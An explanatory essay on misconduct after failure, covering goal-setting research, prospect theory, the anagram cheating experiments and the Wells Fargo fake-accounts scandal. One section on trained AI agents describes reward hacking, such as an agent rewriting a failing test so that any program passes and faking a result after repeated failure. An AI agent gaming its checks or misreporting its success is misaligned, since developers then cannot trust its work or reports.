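# Unmet goals, loss framing and gambling for resurrection: misconduct under failure in people, firms and trained AI agents

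## Three explanations of rule-breaking after failure

People and organizations that are failing sometimes cheat, hide their losses or stake what they have left on a desperate bet. Psychologists and economists have long studied this behaviour in salespeople, bank managers, traders and student volunteers. AI researchers now see something similar in models that work alone on long tasks, fail several times and then fake the result. Explanations of the human cases usually rely on one of three ideas: a missed goal makes it tempting to claim success falsely, losses make people seek risk, and someone who no longer bears the downside of a gamble gains by taking it.

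Any of the three explanations can account for the same small lie. For example, a woman who sells phone contracts has a quota of 20 a month. On the last afternoon of the month she has sold 19, and she enters a twentieth sale to a customer who does not exist.

Perhaps she just wanted to reach 20. That was her goal, reporting 20 is more satisfying than reporting 19, and she needed only one false line to do it, so she might have lied even with no bonus at stake. Or perhaps she lied for the money. She had been counting on the month's bonus and would certainly lose it if she reported 19. The false sale gave her some chance of keeping it and some chance of ending up worse off, and people who face a certain loss often prefer to gamble. Or perhaps she was about to lose her job anyway. If her manager was going to dismiss her for missing the quota again, she had nothing more to lose by being caught,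 and the company would have to deal with the consequences.

An employer who wanted to prevent the next false sale would drop the quota if the first explanation were right, describe the bonus differently if the second were, and make sure the salesperson still had something to lose if the third were.

### Goals as reference points

Research on goals distinguishes a specific target, such as 20 sales, from the vague instruction to do one's best. Reaching a specific target brings psychological rewards, such as satisfaction with oneself. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) suggest that people get a similar reward from merely claiming to have reached the target, and suffer psychologically when they admit that they missed it. They build on Lewicki's older model of deception, in which people weigh what they expect to gain from a lie against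 what they expect to lose, and tend to underestimate the loss because they excuse their own lies too readily. Schweitzer and colleagues expected false claims both with "reward goals", which have a prize attached, such as a trip to Hawaii for selling 30 cars, and with "mere goals", which have none, such as running five miles today. They expected reward goals to produce more of them.

Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argue in *Goals as reference points* that falling short of even an arbitrary goal hurts because the goal serves as a reference point, the level against which a person judges an outcome a gain or a loss. Collins retells one of their examples in *Reference dependence*. Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets herself a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, very tired, at 35. Both have beaten their usual number by ten, but Sally should be pleased and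 Trish disappointed.

A weakness of this explanation is that a goal is only one possible reference point. Collins also lists what a person has now, what she has recently been used to, and what she expected. A 5 percent pay rise is a gain compared with current pay but a loss to someone who expected 10 percent. A theorist who picks the reference point after seeing the behaviour can explain nearly anything, so the explanation is testable mainly when someone deliberately sets or changes the reference point, by assigning a goal or describing the same pay differently.

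### Why a sure loss can look worse than a gamble

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options and provides the arithmetic behind the claim that losses make people seek risk. Its value function turns a gain or loss of *x* dollars, measured from the reference point, into a number for how good or bad it seems. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gave the function the following form, in which the numbers are the median estimates from their experiment.

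$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent, 0.88, is below 1, so each further dollar counts for a little less than the one before it. Losing a second $50 adds less pain than losing the first. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity. The loss-aversion coefficient, 2.25, makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

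Suppose the saleswoman's bonus is 50 dollars and she already thinks of it as hers. An honest report costs her the 50 dollars. If she files a false report, she has an even chance of losing nothing and an even chance of being caught, in which case she loses the bonus and pays a 50-dollar fine, for a total loss of 100. Her average loss is 50 dollars either way. But under the value function, the sure loss has a value of about −70, while a loss of 100 dollars has a value of about −129, so an even chance of it is worth about −65. She therefore files the false report, because the gamble is less bad than the sure loss.

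That figure still needs adjusting, because in prospect theory people also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, an even chance of a loss counts as roughly 45 percent, which raises the gamble's value to about −59 and makes it even more attractive.

Loss aversion and risk-seeking for losses are separate claims, though people often confuse them. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Risk-seeking for losses means preferring a gamble to a sure loss of the same expected size. It is one half of what psychologists call the reflection effect, in which people who play safe with gains gamble when they face losses. A person could have either tendency without the other. In the calculation above, the preference for the gamble comes from the curve of the value function. The loss-aversion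 multiplier of 2.25 applies equally to the sure loss and the gamble, so removing it leaves −31 against −29, with the gamble still ahead. If the multiplier stays but the exponent is set to 1, which straightens the curve, both options come to −112.5. Tversky and Kahneman themselves put more emphasis on the weighting of probabilities, with the curve strengthening the effect.

Loss aversion matters when a gamble can end on either side of the reference point. Suppose the employer tells the saleswoman that the 50 dollars is an extra she has yet to earn, separate from her salary. Her payoffs are the same, but an honest report of 19 now leaves her at zero, and a false report gives her an even chance of gaining or losing 50. The gain is worth 31 to her and the loss −70, for an average of about −20, so she reports 19. Here the result depends on the loss-aversion coefficient; if it were 1, she would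 be indifferent. The first description of her pay was an example of loss framing, which presents the same payoffs as money she could lose instead of money she could win. With these numbers, she reports falsely under the first description and honestly under the second.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, slightly lower than the earlier figure. With this coefficient, the false report in the gain version comes to about −15, so she still refuses to make it. In the loss version, she prefers the gamble whatever the coefficient is.

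People's preference for gambling over a sure loss is weaker than the term "risk-seeking" suggests. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose, over three sessions, between gambles and lists of sure amounts. The median student treated an even chance of losing 100 dollars as equal to a sure loss of 42, and so would accept an average loss of 50 dollars to avoid a sure loss of just over 42. The preference is real, but a mild distaste for lying would be enough to outweigh that 8-dollar difference.

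Whether people seek risk when facing losses also depends on the odds. The students made risk-seeking choices 87 percent of the time when the chance of the larger loss was one half or more, but risk-averse choices 80 percent of the time when it was 10 percent or less. The median student treated a 5 percent chance of losing 100 dollars as equal to a sure loss of 8 dollars, although the average loss is only 5. Prospect theory therefore predicts extra caution from someone who would probably get away with cheating but would be ruined if caught. If such a person cheats anyway, the likelier reason is that the gamble is favorable on average.

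The students also had no money at risk, because they received a flat fee whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defend this by citing other experiments in which real payoffs made little difference, including one in Beijing where students earned about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. But the Beijing students could only win money, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people gamble when they face large, real losses.

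### Taking a risk and breaking a rule

Limited liability caps how much a decision-maker can lose, and others bear any loss beyond that. When the decision-maker is near the cap, a bet that loses money on average can still be worth taking to them, because a win saves them and a loss falls on someone else, such as the deposit insurer of an insolvent bank. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

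Limited liability and risk-seeking for losses both explain why a person takes a risk, but not why a person breaks a rule. *Goals Gone Wild*, a critical review of goal setting in companies by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, treats distorted risk-taking and unethical behaviour as separate side effects of ambitious goals. In one of its cases, Continental Illinois, an American bank, took ruinous risks, but the review describes no lying. In 1976 the bank's chairman announced that within five years its lending would match that of any other bank. To reach that goal, the bank pursued borrowers aggressively and bought loans from smaller banks that had lent very riskily. The borrowers defaulted on a massive scale, and the government had to bail the bank out.

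The cheating described in the review takes two forms. Mechanics at the retailer Sears, working under a quota of 147 dollars an hour, brought in the money by a forbidden method, charging customers for repairs they did not need. Employees at Bausch & Lomb, chasing sales targets, reported sales that never took place, so the target remained unmet. The phone saleswoman's fake customer is an example of the second form.

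Schweitzer and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants were anonymous and a false claim carried no economic or social penalty. A taste for risk cannot explain lies told under those conditions. Even a person who wants to take a risk may be able to do so legally. The saleswoman, for example, could spend her last afternoon on one difficult client who will probably say no. Risk-seeking therefore explains misconduct only if breaking the rule was itself a gamble and no honest gamble looked as good.

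The explanations also disagree about who should be most tempted. Schweitzer and colleagues expected it to be people who had only just missed their goal, because a small exaggeration is easier to justify to oneself than a large one. They also expected a near miss to be harder to admit, just as a traveller who misses a flight by two minutes imagines having caught it much more than one who misses it by two hours.

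The value function supports only part of this. It treats a shortfall of ten sales as worse than a shortfall of one, so a lie that erases the whole shortfall should be worth more to the person who is further behind. The value of a single sale, however, is highest for the sale that reaches the goal. If the 1992 estimates, which come from bets over dollars, held for sales, going from ten short to nine would be worth about 1.5, going from one short to none would be worth 2.25, and the next sale would be worth only 1. Explaining a concentration of lies just below the target therefore requires another factor, such as Schweitzer and colleagues' point that small lies are easier to tell.

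Risk-seeking for losses predicts no special effect for near misses. Doubling every amount in the bonus example leaves the gamble more attractive by the same proportion. Under limited liability, the relevant distance is to the floor (dismissal or insolvency), and a person can be close to it while very far from any goal.

| Explanation | Distance from the goal | New wording, same payoffs | Who bears the downside |
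|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet goal | Most false claims come just short of the goal | Naming a specific target raises false claims, even with no money attached | Others need not bear any of it |
| Risk-seeking for losses | Any shortfall will do, if the gamble could erase it | Describing pay as a possible loss raises risk-taking | The effect appears even when the gambler bears all of it |
| Limited liability | Closeness to the floor matters, whatever the goal | No effect | The effect depends on others bearing part of it |

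In ordinary work, the conditions in these columns rarely occur separately. A salesperson with a target is probably also counting on a bonus and at risk of losing her job, and an employer who rewrites the bonus scheme usually changes the amounts as well as the wording.

### Reward, penalty and shortcut in a trained agent

A trained agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, such as running programs and editing files, and that its developers trained partly by reward. Reward is a number that a scoring program assigns to an attempt. Training then adjusts the model so that behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts becomes more frequent. The agent does not receive this reward the way the saleswoman receives a bonus. Suppose the task is to write a program that passes 20 tests, with a reward of 1 for passing them all and 0 otherwise. An agent stuck at 19 can stop and report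 that one test still fails, which is an honest failure. Or it can take a shortcut, a way of obtaining the reward or passing the test that the instructions forbid or the task plainly does not intend, such as rewriting the twentieth test so that any program passes. Scoring well through a shortcut without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Employees at the disk-drive maker MiniScribe did something similar when they shipped bricks to customers to meet shipping targets, as Ordóñez and colleagues recount. Developers can block the shortcut by locking the test files, or they can attach a penalty, an amount that the scoring program subtracts from the reward when the agent breaks the rule. A penalty leaves the shortcut possible, and how well it deters depends on how likely the agent is to succeed honestly. Loss framing has no obvious effect on these incentives. A scoring program that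 gives 0 for success and −1 for failure ranks every way of behaving in the same order as one that gives 1 and 0, so if talk of losses changes what an agent does, something other than the zero point of its reward must be the cause.

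## False reports of success in the anagram experiment

Schweitzer and colleagues used a word game to test whether an unmet goal leads people to lie, because they needed a task that most people would fail and a report that nobody seemed able to check. Players have one minute to write down as many English words as they can from seven letters, such as AEDBKUG, using each letter no more than once per word. Names do not count. The researchers first tried the game on 70 people to find a score that only about one in ten could reach, which was nine words.

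In the experiment, 154 undergraduates played two practice rounds and seven real ones. The researchers told 57 of them to do their best. Another 44 had a goal of nine words per round but were not paid for meeting it. The remaining 53 had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. Everyone in the first two groups received $10 at the start. Each person in the third group got an envelope with 14 one-dollar bills, enough for seven successes, and had to return any money they had not earned.

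After the last round, the participants checked their own work. They had Scrabble dictionaries, at least 25 minutes and an answer sheet separate from the workbook containing their words. On the sheet, they ticked one of two boxes for each round to report only whether they had made nine or more valid words. The do-your-best group did the same, although nine had never been their goal. The experimenters left the room before the checking began. Nobody wrote a name on anything, and the workbooks and answer sheets went into separate sealed boxes, so participants had good reason to think that no one could compare the two.

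The researchers could still match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning whose they were, because each participant had played a final round with a unique set of letters that appeared on both. They counted an overstatement whenever someone claimed nine words for a round but had made fewer.

| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal with $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 44 | 53 |
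| Rounds in which they really made nine words | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Participants with at least one false claim | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with eight valid words | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |
| False claims in rounds with seven or fewer (calculated from the published averages) | about 5 of 324 (2%) | about 4 of 239 (2%) | about 20 of 248 (8%) |

Most people were honest. Even in the paid group, seven out of ten never made a false claim, and those who did usually admitted missing the goal in other rounds.

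The goal-only group matters most for the unmet-goal explanation, because its members gained no money by lying, but its result is also the weakest. Ten of its 44 members made a false claim, compared with six of the 57 in the do-your-best group. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.048. If goals had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 5 percent of the time. The p-value is just under the usual limit of 0.05, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.10. The evidence for a difference between the paid group and the do-your-best group is stronger, with a one-sided p-value of 0.005, and the difference is significant on either kind of test.

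The paid group lied more than the goal-only group (30.2 versus 22.7 percent), as Schweitzer and colleagues had expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment does not establish whether the money affected lying.

Before the seven rounds, participants with a goal answered questions about how committed they were to it. The more committed ones made more words, but those who later lied were no more committed than those who did not. This also fits poorly with the theory that people lie to enjoy the feeling of having reached a goal, since those who care most about the goal should then be the most tempted.

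### One word short

Participants lied more often when they had narrowly missed the target. Among those with a goal, 22 lied about some missed rounds and told the truth about others. They averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. Because this compares rounds played by the same people, the difference cannot simply be due to better players being less honest.

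The last row of the table shows that players in the goal-only group almost never made false claims when they were two or more words short, about as rarely as players in the do-your-best group. In the paid group, more than half of the roughly 36 false claims came from such rounds. A few persistent liars may account for many of these, but money seems to have led some people to tell bigger lies than a goal alone did.

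Desperation is a poor explanation for this pattern. A false tick earned the same $2 whether the player had made three words or eight, and it looked the same on the answer sheet, so a bigger lie was no more likely to be exposed. Someone who lied because they couldn't bear to fail would have had the most reason to lie in the worst rounds. But the lie was easier to excuse the closer the player had come to the goal, as Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted. Nishioka (2018), in *Goal-setting and Unethical Behavior*, adds that people take a near miss as a sign that success was likely, so the false claim seems close to something that could have happened.

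Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, put a similar idea into a formula. A worker who has produced *q* units and gets a bonus *B* for reaching a target *t* will lie if

$$U(B) > G(t-q)$$

where *U* is the value of the bonus to that worker and *G* is the guilt from overstating output by *t − q* units. They assume that guilt never falls as the lie grows. The bonus is worth the same at any distance from the target, so the worker is most likely to lie when the gap is small.

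Under the formula, a worker desperate for the bonus would value it highly and might lie even when far below the target. If lies are common one unit short of the target and rare below that, most of the liars must have had so little to gain that slightly more guilt would have stopped them. Two dollars, or the pleasure of ticking "yes", could plausibly be that small a gain.

Some of the false reports may have been honest mistakes. A participant who writes down nine words, one of them invalid, may sincerely report nine, while someone with only five valid words is unlikely to do so by mistake. Schweitzer and colleagues argue against carelessness because careless people should also understate their results, and participants with goals overstated far more often than they understated. But accepting an invalid word can only raise a count, so this kind of mistake would not produce understatements.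 The workbooks of participants with a goal also had nine numbered boxes on each page, which may have encouraged them to fill the last box with a doubtful word and then count it. The 15 percent rate in the do-your-best group gives some idea of how common honest mistakes were, though it would be too low an estimate for participants with goals if the boxes had that effect.

Cadsby and colleagues dealt with much of this problem in a similar word game with 158 business and economics students in Canada. Another student marked each workbook against a list of valid words and returned it to its owner, who could change the marks. The researchers counted it as active cheating only if a player overruled a correct mark. The near-miss pattern held even under this much stricter definition. Among players who could earn a bonus for nine words, the odds of active cheating for the bonus fell by about 85 percent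 with each additional word they were short. Some players may still have sincerely disagreed with the marker, since about a quarter of the extra words they claimed in this way brought them no money.

In both word games, how close players came depended on their skill and on the letters they got. Nishioka instead assigned small and large misses at random in two experiments with a simulated job. The experiments also varied whether progress toward the goal had slowed before the deadline. Nishioka expected a near miss to be less tempting after a slowdown, because people would have stopped believing they could succeed. The experiments gave some support for this prediction.

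### Lying before taking the money

Only one of the 53 paid participants in the original experiment admitted missing the goal and kept the money anyway, taking $9 when the answer sheet justified $8. But 16 made at least one false claim that entitled them to extra money. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that deception helps people justify themselves, since many who would not simply pocket two dollars will take the money after ticking a box to claim they earned it.

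If so, greed alone cannot explain the lies, since the greediest participants would simply have kept all 14 dollars. Participants returned their unearned money together with their answer sheets, so anyone who ticked "no" seven times and handed back an empty envelope would have left obvious evidence of theft. A false "yes" left no evidence that the participant knew of. Some people may have lied first because they did not want to look like thieves, even to a stranger who would never learn their names.

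### Whether the result is typical

The experiment became part of a dispute in 2009, when Ordóñez and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that management scholars had overstated the benefits of goals and largely ignored the harm. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting and thought it might be the most effective tool a manager has. They replied that the case against goals consisted largely of anecdotes. They accepted the anagram result ("fair enough") but questioned whether it was "a typical finding".

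Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* that most experiments on goals use tasks that leave no room for cheating, so hundreds of them could show that goals improve performance without revealing a side effect on honesty. They compared goals to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that did well in clinical trials before doctors began to report heart attacks among patients. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, five years after its approval.

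They were right that the older experiments cannot show goals are harmless if nobody in them could cheat. The comparison with Vioxx is a good reason to look for side effects, but it does not show how common they are. Their new anecdotes also provide little evidence about dishonesty. In 2002, for instance, General Motors had 28.2 percent of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a goal of 29 percent. Executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company offered interest-free loans to attract buyers while losing money on each vehicle. That may have been a terrible decision, but it involved no false report. Latham and Locke (2009) replied again in *Science and Ethics*, with a subtitle about what should count as evidence against the use of goals.

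Researchers have since run several more experiments in which people can cheat. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014) studied what happens when one hard goal follows another. The original experiment could not show this, because participants reported on all seven rounds at the end. According to the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals*, students in the newer experiment solved problems in five rounds and reported their own scores, earning $1 for each goal they met. One group had high goals throughout, one had low goals, one had goals that rose from round to round, and one had goals that fell. A fifth group just tried to do its best. The students expected to throw their worksheets away, but hidden codes let the researchers compare the worksheets with the reports.

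Students falsified their scores most when their goals were high throughout or started high and then fell. In surveys before each round, these students also reported feeling more worn out. Welsh and Ordóñez conclude that striving for hard goals uses up self-control, which psychologists call depletion, and that this makes people more likely to cheat. Students with falling goals were among those who cheated most even though their task was getting easier. But they faced their hardest goals in the first round, and depletion from earlier rounds cannot explain lies told then.

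There are other reasons to doubt the role of depletion. *Development of a within subject repeated measures ego depletion paradigm* says the effect is almost certainly much smaller than psychologists once thought and that many studies of it had fewer than 20 people per group. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* reports that Welsh and Ordóñez had 159 students, which is about 32 for each pattern of goals. When people miss goal after goal, something else, such as frustration, may also cause both the tiredness and the cheating. *Motivated to disengage* proposes instead that high goals change how people reason about right and wrong, making it easier for them to excuse misconduct. This explanation is closer to the self-justification in the anagram experiment.

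Keith (2018), in *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, repeated an American experiment with a design much like that of Welsh and Ordóñez, but did not find the expected differences in unethical behaviour. The 101 participants worked on a search task for five rounds with consistently high goals, increasingly high goals or instructions to do their best. Half of them learned at the outset how their goals would develop. Those with rising goals found them less fair and felt less committed to them.

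Keith's result weakens the case that repeated goals have a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. An experiment with about 34 people per type of goal has only about an even chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 30 percent of participants lying, which is roughly the difference Schweitzer and colleagues found between their do-your-best and paid groups.

In *The effect of performance goals and evaluation standard on cheating*, Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2026) reported two larger, preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They told German university students that the tasks were being tried out for an aptitude test. Half the students also heard that it was important to make a very good impression and that they could earn up to €5 extra by performing well. In the laboratory version, with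 238 students, the experimenter revealed a link on the blackboard to some of the answers, took a staged phone call and hurried out of the room. Two assistants posing as students then watched the others' screens.

The test included anagrams that had no solution, and 38 percent of the students claimed to have solved at least one of them. The odds of such a claim were 1.36 times as high among students instructed to make a good impression (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 2.31), so the data are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. In an online version with 253 students, 49 percent claimed to have solved an impossible anagram, and the instruction made almost no difference. It did raise the odds that online students answered at least one very hard knowledge question correctly, presumably by looking it up, but in the laboratory the estimated effect on such questions was in the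 opposite direction.

These inconsistent results are less relevant to the anagram experiment than the papers' titles suggest. Fritz and colleagues use "performance goal" to mean the wish to appear competent. Participants had no target number to reach, so they could not miss it by one. The online instruction also barely changed how much students said they wanted to appear competent. The two experiments still cast doubt on the broader idea that wanting to do well in front of others reliably makes students cheat.

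### Separating the target from pay and comparison

*Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) compares outcome goals, which call for a certain result, with learning goals, which ask people to develop their skills. In field and laboratory studies, people with outcome goals became preoccupied with avoiding failure and engaged in questionable conduct to prevent it, especially when the goals were hard. The paper reports that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without lowering performance. *How to Set Goals That Lessen the Temptation to Cheat* (2020) describes what appears to be one of the laboratory studies, in which 231 university students worked on three rounds of anagrams. In the last round, they only had to tick a box next to each anagram they had solved.

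The result fits the unmet-goal explanation fairly well. Science Trends' *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality* points out that someone trying to learn benefits from partial progress but gains nothing from falsely reporting success. But the students in the outcome-goal group also heard that the task would evaluate their performance, so they may have worried about how they would look, with or without a target.

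Pay is just as hard to separate from the target. Cadsby and colleagues compared three ways of paying students for the same word game. Some earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, others earned 40 cents a word, and a third group competed for $3.60 bonuses that went to roughly the top 15 percent. Productivity was about the same in all three groups, but 46 percent of the students with a target actively cheated at least once, compared with 25 percent of those paid by the word and 26 percent of those in the competition.

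Cadsby and colleagues take this as support for the economist Michael Jensen's argument that companies should stop tying pay to targets. It is less clear that the target itself caused the cheating. For a student with eight words, a false ninth was worth $3.60 under the target scheme and only 40 cents under the piece rate, so someone who cared only about money would also have cheated more near the target. The researchers also ran each scheme in a single session, so anything unusual about one session could have affected the comparison. One student in the piece-rate group made 38 of the group's 79 false claims, so paying by the word does not prevent all cheating.

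In *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (2017, revised June 2026), Chao and Larkin tried to separate these influences in an experiment with a task that required real effort. They varied the target, the pay and whether participants compared their results with other people's. Targets alone produced very little cheating. Cheating rose substantially when Chao and Larkin added a social comparison or raised the pay for additional output.

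This may be compatible with the goal-only result from 2004, which it seems to contradict and which was statistically fragile. In the 2004 experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues told participants that "many students were able to create 9 or more words" in previous studies. A student who made eight had missed the goal and also, apparently, done worse than many of her peers. If the remark worked as a social comparison, the false claims in the goal-only group were partly attempts to keep up with other students, and a goal without the remark might have produced fewer of them.

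## Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

From at least 2002 until 2016, thousands of branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, met sales quotas by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Staff could lose their jobs if they reported honestly, whereas the students in the anagram study kept everything they had earned if they were honest and stood to gain at most a couple of dollars by lying.

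Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from three documents. Four independent directors and the law firm Shearman & Sterling interviewed 100 people to produce Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charged five former executives in its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*. A month later the bank settled with prosecutors, and the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* includes a statement of facts that the bank admitted was true.

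The admitted facts are the most reliable of the three sources, because the OCC's notice sets out one side's accusations and the directors had their own reputations to protect. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that the directors published their report two weeks before the shareholders' meeting, and that a firm that advises shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors. This gives more reason to doubt what they wrote about the board than what they wrote about the branches.

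### From last year's sales to a daily quota

The quotas served a strategy called cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo regularly told investors how many products the average household had with the bank. Its slogan was "Eight is Great", and the average was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

Managers based each year's sales plan on the number of products sold the year before and added growth, usually 10 percent or more. In 2002 one manager proposed 4 percent, but Carrie Tolstedt, who ran regional banking and later the whole branch business (the Community Bank), asked for 10 to 15 percent. According to the OCC, the goals rose every year from 2002 until 2013.

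Fake accounts counted as sales, so they made the next year's goal harder. Suppose a branch can sell 900 products a year honestly and invents another 100 to reach a goal of 1,000. If the goal rises 10 percent a year and honest sales stay flat, the branch has to invent 200 the next year to reach 1,100, and 310 the year after to reach 1,210. Regional managers described this problem to their superiors, and the bank later admitted that senior leaders rarely took the fake sales out of the baseline.

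Wells Fargo's directors found that people in the Community Bank called the sales plans "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. The regions passed the goals down to branches and individual bankers. Reports called "Motivators" ranked managers against one another, and scorecards updated daily showed all employees how far behind the plan they were. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and each manager had to run between the lines to a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

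Bonuses were small compared with this pressure. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter. About 11 a day brought $500, and 13 brought $800. A quarter has roughly 63 working days, so moving from the first level to the second took about 126 extra sales and paid about two dollars for each. A banker only a few sales short of the second level near the end of the quarter had more at stake in each sale, because those few sales decided the whole extra $250.

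Dismissal was the larger threat. According to the OCC, the bank dismissed about 8,520 employees for poor sales performance between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016. One branch manager received a formal warning after her branch reached 98 percent of its goal in one quarter and 90 percent in the next. In 2009 an internal investigator heard that staff had got into trouble for reaching only 104 and 110 percent of their goals, apparently because a regional president wanted 120 percent.

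The directors accepted that some people lost their jobs for missing goals, but did not establish how many. Two witnesses told them that the Community Bank's personnel department gave instructions around 2013 or 2014 to stop these dismissals. The OCC says the bank issued such guidance only after it abolished the goals in October 2016.

### Fake accounts and unwanted ones

Employees called their methods "gaming". They opened checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards in the names of existing customers, sometimes with forged signatures. A new account often earned sales credit only if it had money in it, so employees transferred money from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as simulated funding. They also replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses with false ones, in some cases to keep the customers from finding out.

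Other accounts were genuine but useless. Bankers talked customers into second and third checking accounts, or signed up their own relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. These accounts resemble the needless repairs at Sears, while an account opened without the customer's knowledge is closer to the phone saleswoman's fictitious twentieth sale.

Consultants from PricewaterhouseCoopers identified about 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016. That number probably includes some accounts that customers wanted, but the bank admitted in the settlement to "millions" of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016, so the order of magnitude is not in dispute.

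The number of employees involved is much less certain. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of whom worked in branches. The Department of Justice obtained an admission that "thousands" broke the law or behaved unethically, while the OCC alleged "hundreds of thousands". The OCC reached its figure partly by extrapolating from one automated check for simulated funding, which flagged about 30,000 employees a month. A flag did not prove misconduct, but the bank's own security staff had reason to suspect that misconduct was common. They once set up a few undercover accounts for fictitious customers, and within 24 hours two employees had ordered debit cards for these customers and attested that they had spoken to them.

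Nobody seems to have worked out how many employees could have met their goals honestly. The phrase "50/50 plan" gives a rough upper limit on the share of regions that could, and the true share must have been lower, since some regions met their goals with the help of fake sales. From 2012 the bank regularly lowered its goals mid-year because they were unachievable, and employees still largely missed them. James Strother, the bank's former general counsel, agreed under questioning that people could not meet even the lowered goals "with the cheating".

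### What managers did with the warnings

In 2002, after the bank dismissed a group of employees in Fort Collins, Colorado, for gaming, the Community Bank set up a task force, which introduced ethics training and changed some bonus plans. In 2004 an internal investigator found that gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Almost all the employees concerned said they had cheated to keep their jobs. The investigator recommended that the bank stop threatening to dismiss people who missed their goals, but the bank kept both the goals and the threat.

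Complaints kept arriving for another decade. In 2010 an employee wrote to Tolstedt and Strother that the goals were now high enough to "force the staff to cheat". By 2012 several regional heads were objecting too. Senior leaders suspected the regional heads of bargaining for easier goals and told them to manage their staff better. The leaders also worried that stricter rules would discourage bankers from making legitimate sales. Many of the witnesses said that Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the Community Bank's planning, thought it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one.

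When the *Los Angeles Times* wrote about the cheating in October 2013, John Stumpf, the chief executive, asked how many people the bank had dismissed for it. It was about 1 percent of the Community Bank's workforce in a year, which he and Tolstedt took as good news because it seemed to show that the other 99 percent were honest. Raphaelson found a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. The directors pointed out that the 1 percent included only those who had been caught, and that it was a different 1 percent every year, so the total kept growing.

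The bank caught few employees because it hardly looked for them. Employees could open an account in its computer system without evidence that the customer had agreed. Until about 2012 the bank relied only on complaints from customers and colleagues. When it began to search its own data, it looked mainly for simulated funding and altered phone numbers. In 2013 one of the criteria for investigating an employee was 50 suspicious accounts within five months. After the newspaper articles, the Community Bank suspended the searches for about seven months. It resumed them in July 2014 with a threshold so high that it referred an average of three of the 30,000 flagged employees to investigators each month.

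The OCC alleges that the Community Bank chose these thresholds to avoid dismissing more people. The former head of corporate investigations partly supported this, testifying that the unit's leaders "absolutely" wanted to keep dismissals down. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals and received a figure of 230, which covered only some of them. The directors learned of the 5,300 from the settlements the bank signed in September 2016.

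### Penalties and their current status

Under those settlements the bank paid $185 million to the city of Los Angeles and two federal regulators, the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to end the federal criminal and civil investigations. That included $500 million for investors, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it kept to the terms for three years. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* puts the total cost of the scandal, including payments to customers, at more than $5 billion.

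In 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at about $1.95 trillion, which was probably the most damaging restriction the bank faced. It lifted the cap in June 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its order on March 5, 2026. All 12 enforcement actions against the bank from the 2010s are now closed. As of March 2026, one public agreement with the OCC remained, signed in September 2024 and covering controls against money laundering.

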